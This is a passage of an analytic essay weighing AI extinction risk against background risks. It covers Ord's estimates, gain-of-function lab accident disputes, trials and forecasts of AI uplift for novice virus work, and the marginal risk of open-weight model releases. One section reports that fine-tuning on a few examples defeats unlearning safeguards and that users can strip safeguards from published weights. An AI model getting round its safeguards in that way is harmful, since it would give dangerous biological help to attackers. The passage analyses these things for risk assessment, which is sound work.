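A commenter on the LessWrong essay *On extinction risk over time and AI* puts extinction risk from causes other than AI close to zero. They see a moderate probability, over several decades, of global catastrophes that could disrupt civilisation for millennia but still leave survivors. The nearest threat of extinction would be a kind of biotechnology that the commenter considers at least many decades away without AI. Even its arrival would not mean immediate doom, the commenter argues, since large nuclear arsenals have existed for decades without a global nuclear war.

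The estimates for natural causes strongly support this view, but those for human-made causes support it less clearly. About 96% of the non-AI risk in Ord's table comes from engineered pandemics and two entries for unforeseen or miscellaneous technologies, and these entries have the least evidence. Someone who regards them as speculation is left with Ord's state risks, about 0.003% a year. McAleese calculates that one year of alignment research would reduce AI risk by about 300 times that amount, and he suggests that on these figures humanity could delay superintelligence for a thousand years without accumulating much risk. That delay would add about 3%, which is not trivial under a strict added-risk test.

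Bostrom also considers the state risk of the present world low compared with the transition risk of AI. *Superintelligence 27*, an online discussion of his book, reports an objection from Kenzi Amodei based on the "Great Filter", the idea that some obstacle must stop almost all life from spreading through space, because astronomers see no sign that any has. If the obstacle lies in humanity's future, background risk may be much higher than human history suggests. The obstacle would probably not be AI, because an AI that destroyed its makers could still spread through space and be seen. But the obstacle may equally lie in the past, for example if life rarely begins, so the lack of visible alien life is weak evidence for any particular value of *d*.

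Even if we accept Ord's estimates of non-AI risk in full, the assumptions in the table still lead to a wait of 34 years. Launching immediately at a 10% risk would be justified only if background risk were at least 0.56% a year, or about 43% over a century, which is several times Ord's estimate.

Slow safety research could more easily justify an early launch. With Ord's background risk and a 10% chance of AI disaster, launching at once is best if research removes less than about 0.8% of the remaining AI risk each year. Someone who expects alignment research to keep achieving almost nothing therefore has a better argument for launching early than someone who is merely worried about pandemics. But most people with that view of alignment research also think the risk is far above 10%. At 50%, launching at once is best only if research removes less than about 0.09% of the remaining risk each year.

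A very low starting risk from AI would also remove the reason to wait. Growiec and Prettner list experts' guesses of AI risk that range from 0% (Yann LeCun) through about 50% (Geoffrey Hinton and Paul Christiano) to almost 100% (Eliezer Yudkowsky and Roman Yampolskiy). If LeCun is right, there is no reason to wait even when background risk is tiny, because there is no AI risk to reduce. Disagreement over background risk matters less to the decision than disagreement over AI risk.

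Catastrophes short of extinction complicate the result. A nuclear war that killed half of humanity would not count toward *d*, but it might lead frightened governments to build AI carelessly. AI may also raise the risk of an engineered pandemic before it becomes able to prevent one.

### Aaronson's Faust parameter

Some people would accept a risk of extinction from AI even if AI did nothing to reduce other dangers. In *Should GPT exist?* (2023), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson defines a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept for everyone to learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He says his own might be as high as 2%.

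Aaronson's 2% happens to match the 1.96% in the first example, but the two have different justifications. The launch rule allows a risk because a larger one would otherwise build up. Aaronson accepts a risk for the sake of knowledge, such as a correct theory of quantum gravity or an explanation of consciousness, so his parameter works like an allowance in an added-risk test. The argument about accumulation applies to it, since 35 such bargains would give humanity only an even chance of survival. He could reply that the bargain is available only once, because it already covers every question that has an answer.

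Aaronson was working on AI safety at OpenAI when he wrote the post, which defends the continued existence of language models such as ChatGPT. He says curiosity and wonder are central to his view. He also argues that ChatGPT had killed nobody as far as he knew, that a ban would require force or intense social pressure, and that the public would stop listening to warnings if experts called every rude chatbot dangerous. These are reasons to tolerate the models of early 2023, but they provide little support for running a 2% risk of extinction with a much more powerful successor.

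Aaronson also compares AI with nuclear power. In the 1970s and 1980s, campaigners who were certain they were saving the world made nuclear power so expensive that countries burned more fossil fuel, which worsened climate change. In Graham and Wiener's terms, the campaigners had overlooked a countervailing risk. The comparison gives good reason to ask which other risks a ban on AI would leave in place. But a country that abandons nuclear power can build reactors later. Aaronson also adds that the verdict on the campaigners could be reversed again, for instance if global warming turned out to be preventing an ice age.

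A commenter on the post calls Aaronson inconsistent, arguing that nobody can reasonably put the risk from AI below 30%. Anyone who agreed and had a Faust parameter of 2% would have to oppose building it. Some readers took the 2% for Aaronson's own estimate of AI risk. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, he distinguishes the two, though he also gives a probability of about 2% that the race to build generative AI will play a central part in causing human extinction. He thinks it is about as likely, or perhaps more likely, to play a central part in saving humanity, and he favours proceeding "with extreme caution".

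That is closer to a net-risk test. If the two probabilities are equal, the extinctions AI causes and those it prevents roughly cancel out, and knowledge can be the deciding factor. But Aaronson also writes that even before AI, he put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the coming century far above 2%, because of nuclear war, climate change and ecological collapse. He adds that AI has certainly not lowered that chance. If so, AI has not yet passed a net-risk test against the no-AI baseline, and he is relying on what it might do later.

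Aaronson's later remarks are a reason to give his numbers less weight. In *On being wrong about AI*, he says with some irony that he got the 2% estimate by taking the geometric mean of about 50%, which his friends who worry about AI would consider sane, and about 0.1%, which his other friends would consider sane. He gives a much higher probability to a catastrophe that involves AI in some way. In another post, *Quips are what I've got*, he says he has no belief system for deciding whether to pause AI progress.

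### Faster growth as a way to reduce risk

In the launch rule, waiting reduces AI risk because safety research continues. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that faster progress in technology as a whole usually makes long-term survival more likely.

In a simple model, the yearly risk of catastrophe depends only on how advanced technology is. The total danger at each level of technology is then the yearly risk multiplied by the years spent there. Suppose humanity must pass through a dangerous level that lasts 100 years, with a risk of 0.1% a year, before it reaches permanent safety. Its chance of getting through is 90.5%. If technology advances twice as fast, the dangerous period lasts 50 years and the chance rises to 95.1%. If technology stops advancing at the dangerous level, the yearly risk continues forever and catastrophe is eventually certain.

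If advanced technology never brings the yearly risk down towards zero, catastrophe is certain however fast technology develops. If the risk falls towards zero too slowly, catastrophe is certain at the existing pace, but permanently accelerating development can make survival possible. Acceleration therefore either helps or makes no difference in this model, even when it raises the yearly risk at first.

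The model does not explain why advanced technology would ever become safe, so Trammell and Aschenbrenner add a government that can give up some consumption to reduce risk. Poor societies gain a lot from extra consumption and have less to lose, so at first the government accepts new dangers as they arrive. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so the government spends more on safety. Yearly risk rises and then falls, a pattern they call an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after a similar curve for pollution in growing economies. Long-term survival is possible only if the value of extra consumption declines fast enough, which in their model means a risk aversion above 1.

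In the main example, today's yearly risk is 0.1% and starts to fall about 25 years from now, and humanity has about a 65% chance of long-term survival. A sudden ten-year leap in technology would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points, because it would skip ten years of danger. The settings were chosen partly to match common economic estimates and partly to illustrate the curve clearly, so the 65% is not a forecast.

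The result for a fixed path of technology holds only if every influence on risk speeds up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which technology makes the world more dangerous while separate safety measures improve at their own pace. With one set of values that fits their example, the chance of survival is 13.5% under slow technological growth and zero under faster growth. Speeding up vaccines while holding back the tools for engineering pathogens would probably reduce pandemic risk more than speeding up all research equally.

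Speed also stops being an advantage if the danger comes from introducing new technologies instead of living with them. When each new technology carries a fixed risk, introducing ten of them in five years is as dangerous as introducing them in ten. If haste makes each one more dangerous, faster growth raises the total risk unless governments respond with stronger precautions. That response can sometimes lower the total risk, because some precautions, such as testing wastewater for new diseases, protect against many experiments at once. Others, such as safety equipment, have to be bought for every laboratory. If all of the risk comes from new technologies, stopping altogether is the safest course, even where slowing down would increase risk.

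The argument can also fail if the government responds weakly, because getting richer doesn't protect a society unless it spends more on safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that the government chooses the best policy by its own standards, and they cite Shulman and Thornley's argument that actual policy is far from this. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also warn against using their paper to oppose regulation, since growth reduces risk in their model partly by bringing strict regulation sooner.

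Advanced AI fits these conditions poorly because the result concerns an even acceleration of everything, and AI is a particular technology with its own large transition risk. The example can still show what AI would have to achieve to justify its risk. If AI's only effect on other dangers were to move the world ten years ahead, the gain would offset an AI extinction risk of about 1.1%. A larger advance could justify more risk, but only if AI sped up protective technologies at least as much as dangerous ones.

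Slowing AI down early may also achieve less than the launch rule implies, because the rule assumes that safety research reduces risk at a steady rate. Bostrom, by contrast, expects the fastest progress once researchers have an advanced system to study. McAleese expects alignment research to become more relevant as superintelligence gets closer, because researchers will have a better idea of which techniques it will use. If either is right, waiting a year now reduces AI risk less than waiting a year once a system is nearly finished.

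## Pandemic risk and the evidence that AI raises or lowers it

Engineered pandemics make up more than a third of the non-AI risk in Ord's estimates, so an AI that prevented them would remove much of the danger of waiting. An AI that helped people start them would add to the danger of going ahead. One argument for a strict added-risk test is that the risks AI adds are concrete, while the risks it might remove are speculative. If so, there is an *evidential asymmetry*, meaning the evidence is much better for one side of the comparison than for the other. Pandemics are a useful test of this claim, partly because virologists have already had a similar argument about their own experiments.

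### How often a laboratory might start a pandemic

Some virologists alter animal influenza viruses to find out whether the viruses could spread through the air between mammals. They hope to learn which natural strains might cause a pandemic, but a lab worker who caught an altered virus could start one. In 2014 the White House paused new funding for such gain-of-function research on influenza and the SARS and MERS coronaviruses.

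*Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (Lipsitch and Inglesby, 2014) supported the pause on such research and estimated the risk of an accident. High-containment laboratories in the United States had reported four accidental infections over 2,044 laboratory-years, or about 0.2% per laboratory-year. Simple models gave a 5% to 60% chance that one infected worker would set off a global outbreak. Multiplying these probabilities gives a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of a pandemic per laboratory-year.

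They put the deaths from such a pandemic at between 2 million and 1.4 billion. The lower figure looks like a mistake. Under their lowest assumptions, the virus would infect 24% of 7 billion people and kill 1% of those infected, or about 17 million people. Their expected toll of 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths per laboratory-year also fits a lower figure of 17 million.

Ron Fouchier, a virologist in Rotterdam who does this research, used the same American records and reached a very different answer. In his January 2015 letter, *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, he noted that none of the reported infections involved a virus. He therefore started from a rate below one infection per 70,000 worker-years and then allowed for the precautions at his own laboratory.

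| Fouchier's reason for a lower risk | Risk divided by |
|---|---|
| Airtight cabinets, protective clothing and trained staff working in pairs | 10 |
| Vaccinated staff | about 3 |
| Antiviral drugs after any possible exposure | 5 |
| Less virus shed by vaccinated and treated workers | 100 |
| Quarantine | 100 |
| A virus adapted to ferrets, which should spread less well between people | 2 |

Together, these factors divide the risk by nearly 3 million. Assuming the 60% chance of spread, a laboratory with ten workers might start a pandemic about once in 12,000 years without them. With them, Fouchier's estimate is less than once in 33 billion years, longer than the age of the universe.

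Fouchier acknowledges that nobody knows exactly how effective each precaution is, and the factor of ten is his assumption. Multiplying the factors also assumes that each precaution works equally well when the others have failed, but a worker who doesn't notice an exposure will get neither the drug nor the quarantine. The argument as a whole might also be wrong. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the precautions achieve almost nothing, the risk is about one pandemic in 12 million years, about 2,800 times Fouchier's figure.

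Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*, also disputed his starting point. If no event occurs in *n* years of observation, the yearly rate could still plausibly be as high as 3/*n*, because at that rate there is still a 5% chance of seeing none. For 2,044 laboratory-years the limit is 0.15%, not far below the original 0.2%. They added that accidental infections had occurred in or from high-containment laboratories in China, Singapore, Britain, Russia and Taiwan, and that laboratories usually underreport them. They preferred to count hours actually worked. One American government institute had three infections in 634,500 hours, or about 1% per full-time year.

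The American government commissioned a risk assessment from Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* reports the estimated risk, then doubles it to include deliberate misuse and multiplies it by four to include other countries.

| Estimate | What it covers | Chance of starting a pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| Lipsitch and Inglesby, laboratory records | One laboratory for a year | 0.01% to 0.1% |
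| Lipsitch and Inglesby, hours worked | One full-time worker for a year | 0.05% to 0.6% |
| Fouchier | His laboratory for a year | Below 0.000000003% |
| Gryphon Scientific | Accidents in the United States in a year | 0.002% to 0.1% |
| *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* | Accidents and misuse worldwide in a year | 0.016% to 0.8% |

*Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* counts 14 laboratories doing this kind of work on bird flu in 2017. If each had a 0.1% chance per year of starting a pandemic, the chance that at least one would do so within ten years is 13%. At Fouchier's rate, the chance is effectively zero. *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis, cites the dispute as an example of how widely such estimates differ.

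### The value of the research and the American ban

The benefits of the experiments are harder to quantify. Lipsitch and Inglesby argue that they should be compared with what the same money and time could achieve elsewhere, such as through better surveillance or a different approach to vaccines. Supporters can argue that the experiments might lead to unforeseen discoveries, but so might the alternatives. Similarly, a general AI system that designs vaccines should be credited only with what it adds to narrower programs and ordinary research.

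Lipsitch and Inglesby also doubted the experiments' main practical benefit, which was to help governments recognise dangerous strains early. One genetic warning sign appeared in some samples of the 2009 pandemic virus but made it neither deadlier nor more contagious. Nobody had ever identified a pandemic strain in advance, so there was no evidence that the experiments improved prediction. Fouchier replied that other researchers had described substantial benefits, and that natural influenza pandemics occur about every 30 years and are far more likely than laboratory ones.

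His 30-year figure implies that natural pandemics have a probability of about 3.3% a year, which gives a rough break-even point. If natural and laboratory pandemics are equally deadly, a laboratory that adds a risk of 0.1% a year must prevent 3% of natural pandemics to offset it. All 14 laboratories together would have to prevent 42%. At Fouchier's accident rate, almost any benefit would be enough. The net verdict therefore depends on accident estimates that differ by a factor of millions and on a benefit nobody has measured.

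The White House science office issued guidance at the end of the review that began in 2014. In *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed To Reduce Risk*, Ritterson and Casagrande (2017), who were members of the firm that had done the assessment, called for more basic research into laboratory safety. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) goes much further and prohibits federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research.

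The prohibition resembles a strict added-risk test, but its definition of dangerous research involves weighing harms against benefits. Research counts as dangerous only if it could have significant negative consequences for society, and under a footnote, assessors are to weigh those against any contribution to medical countermeasures. Research that might meet the definition needs approval from an independent board. Agency heads can request a faster review in a declared emergency or for national security, if the potential benefits exceed the risks. Purely computational design of biological agents is allowed unless it involves a foreign person, institution or country on the government's list of concerns. Agencies have 180 days to write their own guidance under the policy, and an earlier suspension of this research continues until they have written it and set up the reviews.

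According to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, the American Society for Microbiology objected that the policy would make it harder to respond to future outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer said the country should invest in safer facilities and training instead of "taking the risk of prohibiting research".

### A trial of AI help for novices

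AI could add to pandemic risk most obviously by helping people make a dangerous virus when they otherwise could not. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomised trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt tasks that modelled steps in building a virus. One group of 76 could use the internet but no AI. The other 77 could also use the leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. This comparison measures marginal risk, since people can search the internet anyway.

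Five people (6.6%) in the internet group completed the core tasks, compared with four (5.2%) in the AI group. The difference was not statistically significant. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further through the intermediate steps.

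The trial is weak evidence that AI makes no difference, because so few people succeeded in either group. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The chance of a non-significant result was therefore 64% if AI doubled the odds, and at least 95% if AI had no effect. By itself, such a result makes "no effect" only about one and a half times as credible, relative to "doubled odds", as it was before the trial.

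The trial also left out obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory and combining the steps, so people who can do the separate tasks might still fail at a whole project. It may also understate how much AI could help now, because the models are more than a year old and many participants were inexperienced at using them. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, which suggests that some skills are easier to learn by watching. But an analysis by SecureBio and RAND, two research organisations, found that the models often gave incorrect advice, according to Homeland Security Newswire. If errors were a large part of the problem, more accurate models could help novices more.

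### Forecasts with and without safeguards

A trial can measure skill, but someone must still judge how many people would use it to cause an outbreak. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology or biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters estimated the probability that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028.

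| What the experts assumed | Median yearly risk |
|---|---|
| No particular AI capability | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and DNA orders | 0.4% |

The safeguards in the last row are measures to stop users from tricking models into giving forbidden help, and a law requiring companies that make DNA to check customers and orders. Experts who were asked to imagine these safeguards forecast that they would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk. This shows only that experts expect the safeguards to work.

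Most participants thought AI would not match the virologists until after 2030. By April 2025 OpenAI's o3 model had done so, according to the institute and SecureBio. A later survey gives reason for caution about using the 1.5% figure on the basis of that result. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 forecasters and experts, whose median estimate for 2028 was still 0.3%. That survey used a slightly broader definition of an outbreak and included different people, so the two medians are not strictly comparable. Still, experts' answers about a hypothetical capability may be a poor guide to what experts will believe once it exists.

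The 77 respondents also predicted the results of the novice trial. Their median forecast was a success rate of 12% without AI and 27% with it, but the actual rates were 6.6% and 5.2%. The professional-style forecasters were closest and the virologists were furthest off. After learning the results, 26 of the 65 who answered again lowered their estimate of outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. If a future trial found that AI raised success from 5% to 25%, they would put the risk at about 0.7%. Estimates of the risk varied widely, and in the original survey the middle half ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range.

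GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* models a biological attack by a lone individual. It finds that a rise in AI capability might increase the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by such an attack from 0.15% to 1.0%, adding 12,000 expected deaths a year. It also reports that these estimates are highly uncertain and that the risk is lower with safeguards.

Experience is unlikely to settle which of these numbers is right. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) explains that data on harm caused by AI are scarce, so modellers depend on expert judgement. It makes a partial exception for biological weapons, where the lack of recent attacks sets an upper limit on the risk. But by the 3/*n* rule, it would take 200 years without an attack to rule out a rate of 1.5% a year. The paper also criticises AI companies' safety frameworks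 for basing thresholds on what a model can do instead of on the resulting risk. A company could correctly report whether a model has crossed such a threshold without establishing the probability of a pandemic.

### Measured reductions and promised ones

AI could reduce pandemic risk by helping to detect outbreaks, design vaccines and drugs, or stop people from ordering dangerous DNA. For each of these, a developer could offer evidence at several levels:

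- a model does well on a test
- specialists work better with the model than without it
- an agency or laboratory uses it and gets faster or more accurate results
- fewer outbreaks become pandemics

Only the last is a reduction in pandemic risk, and a claim at the first level is the easiest to make.

Homeland Security Newswire reports that the start-up Radical Numerics says its model can identify both natural and AI-engineered pathogens without an internet connection. If the claim is accurate, the model could be useful in a clinic or at a border, but its effect on outbreaks would depend on who used it and what they did after a warning. The same page describes work on attribution, or finding out who was behind an attack. Better attribution might deter attackers, but AI may also help them design agents that existing methods cannot trace.

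For vaccines and drugs, Hong and colleagues mention demonstrations in which AI systems helped trained researchers work faster. Specialists can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question, which most of the trial's novices could not. This is a point in favour of AI, because vaccine developers are specialists and many would-be attackers are not, though a state weapons programme would have specialists too. A promising vaccine design must also pass clinical trials and be manufactured and distributed before it protects anyone. The novice trial found a gap between test scores and laboratory results, which is a reason to discount test scores when judging AI's benefits for vaccines and drugs as well.

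DNA screening is closest to deployment. The United States has imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, and biosecurity experts have given them what Homeland Security Newswire calls "tempered praise". But a screening rule is a benefit of AI only to the extent that AI improves the screening. A world without advanced AI could adopt the same rule, and its risk might then fall below 0.3%. Comparing a world with AI and safeguards to a world with neither would give AI credit for the safeguards, a mistake like the one in EPA's asbestos baseline.

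The evidence on pandemics supports only part of the claimed asymmetry. The risk that AI adds is better studied than the risk it removes, but it is not well established. The research on added risk includes a randomised trial of what AI adds to novices' abilities and several careful surveys, while the examples of AI reducing risk are mostly demonstrations and company claims. However, the trial found no significant effect on its main outcome, and the surveys record opinions.

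### From large outbreaks to extinction

Nearly all of these figures concern large outbreaks rather than human extinction. It would take about 80,000 epidemics that each killed 100,000 people to kill everyone now alive. The GovAI figures imply an average of about 1.4 million deaths per attack. Even Lipsitch and Inglesby's worst case, with 1.4 billion deaths, would leave about four-fifths of humanity alive.

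Forecasters have also given extinction from biological causes a low probability. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* describes a 2022 tournament with 169 participants, in which both experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions) thought biological threats were less likely than AI or nuclear weapons to cause a catastrophe or human extinction.

Ord puts the risk of extinction or unrecoverable collapse from an engineered pandemic at 1 in 30 over a century, or about 0.034% a year if the risk is constant. The Forecasting Research Institute's figure for a human-caused epidemic of 100,000 deaths is 0.3% a year, only nine times as high. If both rates lasted all century, one in nine such epidemics would have to end in extinction or unrecoverable collapse, which seems far too many for outbreaks of known viruses. More frequent epidemics would explain some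 of the gap. In *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), experts' forecasts imply that the yearly risk of a genetically engineered pandemic will nearly double between the 2020s and the following two decades, then fall after 2050. Pathogens much worse than those in the surveys would have to account for the rest of the gap.

The chance that a large outbreak ends in extinction probably varies enormously from one outbreak to another, so AI could reduce the number of large outbreaks and still raise extinction risk. Suppose AI prevents natural outbreaks that had a probability of 0.3% a year, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing extinction, and adds engineered outbreaks with a probability of 0.1% a year, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance. Large outbreaks would then be less frequent, but AI would have added about 33 times as much extinction risk as it removed.

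The distinction between pandemic deaths and extinction risk can also favour AI. A tool that only speeds up influenza vaccines might save millions of lives and barely change the probability of extinction. A detector that works on previously unseen pathogens could reduce that probability more, even if it prevented fewer ordinary outbreaks. The novice trial provides little evidence about extinction risk either way, because someone who needs a chatbot's help to make a known virus is unlikely to design a pathogen that could kill everyone.

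### How weak evidence can reverse a verdict

Suppose an analyst claims that AI will lower extinction risk by 2 percentage points through better biology and raise it by 1 point through misuse, for a net reduction of 1 point. But the estimate for biology has a standard error of 4 points, while the estimate for misuse has a standard error of only 1.

A cautious reader does not take either number at face value. Before seeing the evidence, the reader has a *prior*, a range of effects they consider plausible. Suppose it is a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 1 point, for both effects. The standard way of combining a prior with an estimate multiplies the estimate by

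*s*²/(*s*² + *e*²)

where *s* is the standard deviation of the prior and *e* is the error of the estimate. The larger the error, the more the estimate shrinks towards zero. The claimed reduction becomes 2 × 1/17, or about 0.12 points. The claimed addition becomes 1 × 1/2, or 0.5 points. The apparent gain of 1 point is now a loss of 0.38 points.

This result doesn't depend on hostility to AI, because the method treats both estimates the same way. EPA reached a similar conclusion less formally when it gave little weight to ozone's uncertain benefit in blocking ultraviolet light. Even so, if the errors in the two estimates are independent, the project still has about a 37% chance of lowering total risk.

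The first reply to the calculation is that the prior is itself a judgement. A reader who thinks larger effects are plausible should shrink both estimates less:

| Standard deviation of the prior | Reduction, points | Addition, points | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 0.12 | 0.50 | Loss of 0.38 |
| 2 points | 0.40 | 0.80 | Loss of 0.40 |
| 4 points | 1.00 | 0.94 | Gain of 0.06 |
| 10 points | 1.72 | 0.99 | Gain of 0.73 |

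The verdict changes at a standard deviation of about 3.7 points. The centre of the prior also matters. Vaccines have saved many lives, so someone might expect new medical technology to reduce risk by 1 point before seeing any evidence about AI. With the original standard deviation, the reduction then becomes 1.06 points, for a net gain of 0.56. An opponent could answer that AI companies have a record of building more dangerous systems each year, and shift the other prior too.

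Another reply is that a catastrophe caused by AI pursuing its own goals is also unprecedented, and nobody can run a randomised trial of it. If analysts discount an AI-designed defence against pandemics because it has never worked in practice, they should discount an AI takeover for the same reason. Under the first prior, an estimated takeover risk of 10 points, with an error of 10 points, would shrink to about 0.1 points. Most people who worry about takeover would say this shows the prior is unreasonable, because it treats a 10% risk as almost impossible before any argument begins. That is a good objection, but people who make it cannot then use the same narrow prior to dismiss large benefits.

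The direct evidence on misuse therefore does not settle the larger comparison. Someone who thinks AI's main danger is takeover is comparing two poorly supported estimates, and the shrinkage calculation gives one more weight than the other only if its error is smaller.

### Who should have to prove what

Requiring proof of a technology's benefits but only suspicion of its harms would block almost any new technology, including some that would have saved lives. The American Society for Microbiology objects to the research ban partly on these grounds. Requiring proof of harm before anyone may object creates the opposite bias, and proof that a technology causes extinction would come too late to prevent it.

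When neither side can prove its case, there are good reasons to put most of the burden of proof on developers. They choose to start the project and profit from it, and they have the models, money and internal test results that the people exposed to the risk lack. Developers also have more reason to overstate how much AI reduces risk than how much it adds, except when alarm about a model makes good publicity. A reader who suspects this should lower the claimed benefit before applying any statistical shrinkage, since a biased estimate can be precise and still wrong.

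The gain-of-function dispute shows the problem with relying on researchers to assess the risks of their own work. Lipsitch and Inglesby argued that people without a clear personal stake should direct the risk assessment. Fouchier, who calculated that his own laboratory was safe for 33 billion years, declared that he worked in the field with public funding and held a related patent. His interest is a reason to have the calculation checked independently, though it does not show that the calculation is wrong. His critics were not neutral either, since they had publicly opposed the experiments. Under the U.S. government's 2026 policy, researchers still assess their own work first. An independent board then reviews potentially dangerous proposals and may audit up to a quarter of the cases in which researchers reported no danger.

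Research funded by an interested party can still provide useful evidence. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, helped fund the novice trial, but the funders had no authority over the design. Hong and colleagues also registered the main outcome in advance and kept the assessors from knowing who had used AI. Developers could fund similar trials of AI's benefits. For example, some randomly chosen public health agencies could receive an AI detection system, and independent researchers could compare how quickly agencies with and without it found new outbreaks.

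Such studies help a developer who is right about the benefits. In the shrinkage example, cutting the error on the claimed 2-point reduction from 4 points to 1 would leave a reduction of 1 point after shrinkage. That is twice the added risk, so the project would pass. Waiting for the results delays any reduction in risk, but on Ord's figures all non-AI risk over three years comes to only about 0.27 percentage points.

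## Open-weight models and the risk they add to existing tools

A company that runs an AI model on its own computers can watch for people planning attacks, tighten the model's safeguards and close accounts. It gives up these powers if it publishes the model's *weights*, the numbers learned in training that determine its answers, because anyone with suitable hardware can then run and alter a private copy. Companies that publish weights, including Meta, have asked regulators to consider the *marginal risk* of a release, meaning the risk it adds to that from existing tools and models. The baseline for that comparison changes each time somebody releases another model.

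### Releases that nobody can recall

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) counts a model as open if its weights are widely available, even if the developer keeps the training data and code secret. The paper calls such a release irreversible. The developer can ask websites to take the files down, but it cannot delete the copies people already have, and those people can pass them on. A licence can forbid harmful uses, but someone planning an attack will ignore it.

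Users can also remove safeguards inside the model by fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on new examples. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples has defeated leading methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge. Most attackers would not need to know how to fine-tune, because one capable team can remove the safeguards and repost the modified model. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data seems to work better, though a user can still supply the material in a prompt.

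A developer cannot withdraw a model's weights after publishing them, so it has a reason to wait whenever waiting would bring better evidence. Waiting also has drawbacks, because some safety research needs direct access to weights, and a hospital may want a model that it can run without sending patients' data to another company.

### Six steps for estimating what a release adds

Kapoor and colleagues were responding to studies that described what an open model could do for an attacker without asking what the attacker could do already. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, presents an MIT study as a cautionary tale of this kind, because it made no comparison with closed models or web search. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists the six steps that Kapoor and colleagues proposed instead. Applied to scam emails, they would go roughly like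 this:

1. Specify the threat: criminals use an open model to write convincing messages to bank customers.
2. Estimate the risk without open models, since criminals already write such messages by hand or with closed models.
3. Describe the existing defences, such as spam filters and checks on unusual payments.
4. Look for evidence that releasing the weights would increase successful fraud.
5. Ask how hard it would be to defend against the increase. Filters may catch the new messages as easily as the old ones.
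6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

The third and fifth steps matter because a model can make an attack easier to attempt without making it more likely to succeed. They also draw attention to remedies outside AI, such as better payment checks.

In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues surveyed seven kinds of misuse and found that past research did not clearly establish the marginal risk in most of them. Based on experience with earlier technology, they thought the marginal risk was low for automated searches for software flaws. Such a judgement can quickly go out of date. In August 2026, OpenAI reported in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. This does not show that their judgement was wrong about the open models of 2024, but that judgement should not be extended to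 an open model with abilities like Astra's.

### The American report of 2024

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Department of Commerce, adopted marginal risk as its standard in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report President Biden had ordered. NTIA counted a risk as marginal only if it was greater than each of three others: the risk from comparable closed models, the risk from other technology (including smaller AI models), and the risk from weights already in circulation. The last comparison mattered mainly for proposals to restrict releases.

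Suppose that the yearly chance of some attack rises as more tools become available:

| Tools available to attackers | Yearly chance of an attack | What the new release adds, compared with this row |
|---|---|---|
| Web search only | 1.0% | 0.5 points |
| Closed models as well | 1.1% | 0.4 points |
| Older open models as well | 1.4% | 0.1 points |
| The new open model as well | 1.5% | |

Under NTIA's conditions, only the last 0.1 points would count towards a decision to restrict the new model. This is the right figure for predicting the effect of a restriction, because attackers would still have everything in the first three rows, but it can't be used to judge whether 1.4% was acceptable.

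According to Akin Gump's *NTIA Releases Report on Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), the NTIA concluded that the government should not restrict the wide availability of weights and recommended monitoring instead. The Benton Institute's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* lists the proposed work, which included measuring how long open models take to catch up with closed ones and left room for later restrictions.

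NTIA also acknowledged that, under this plan, evidence that would justify a restriction might arrive only after a model's release, because most research on what open models can do uses models that developers have already released. It added that distributing another unsafe system is not wise just because equally unsafe ones exist.

### How ten small increases add up

If the yearly chance of an attack starts at 1% and each of ten releases raises it by 10% over the one before, the tenth release brings it to 1% × 1.1^10, or about 2.6%. In the table below, the third column compares each release with the previous one, and the fourth compares it with the starting date. The last column uses a baseline that is updated after the fifth release.

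| Release | Yearly chance | Rise since previous release | Rise since start | Rise since latest baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 1.61% | 10% | 61% | 61% |
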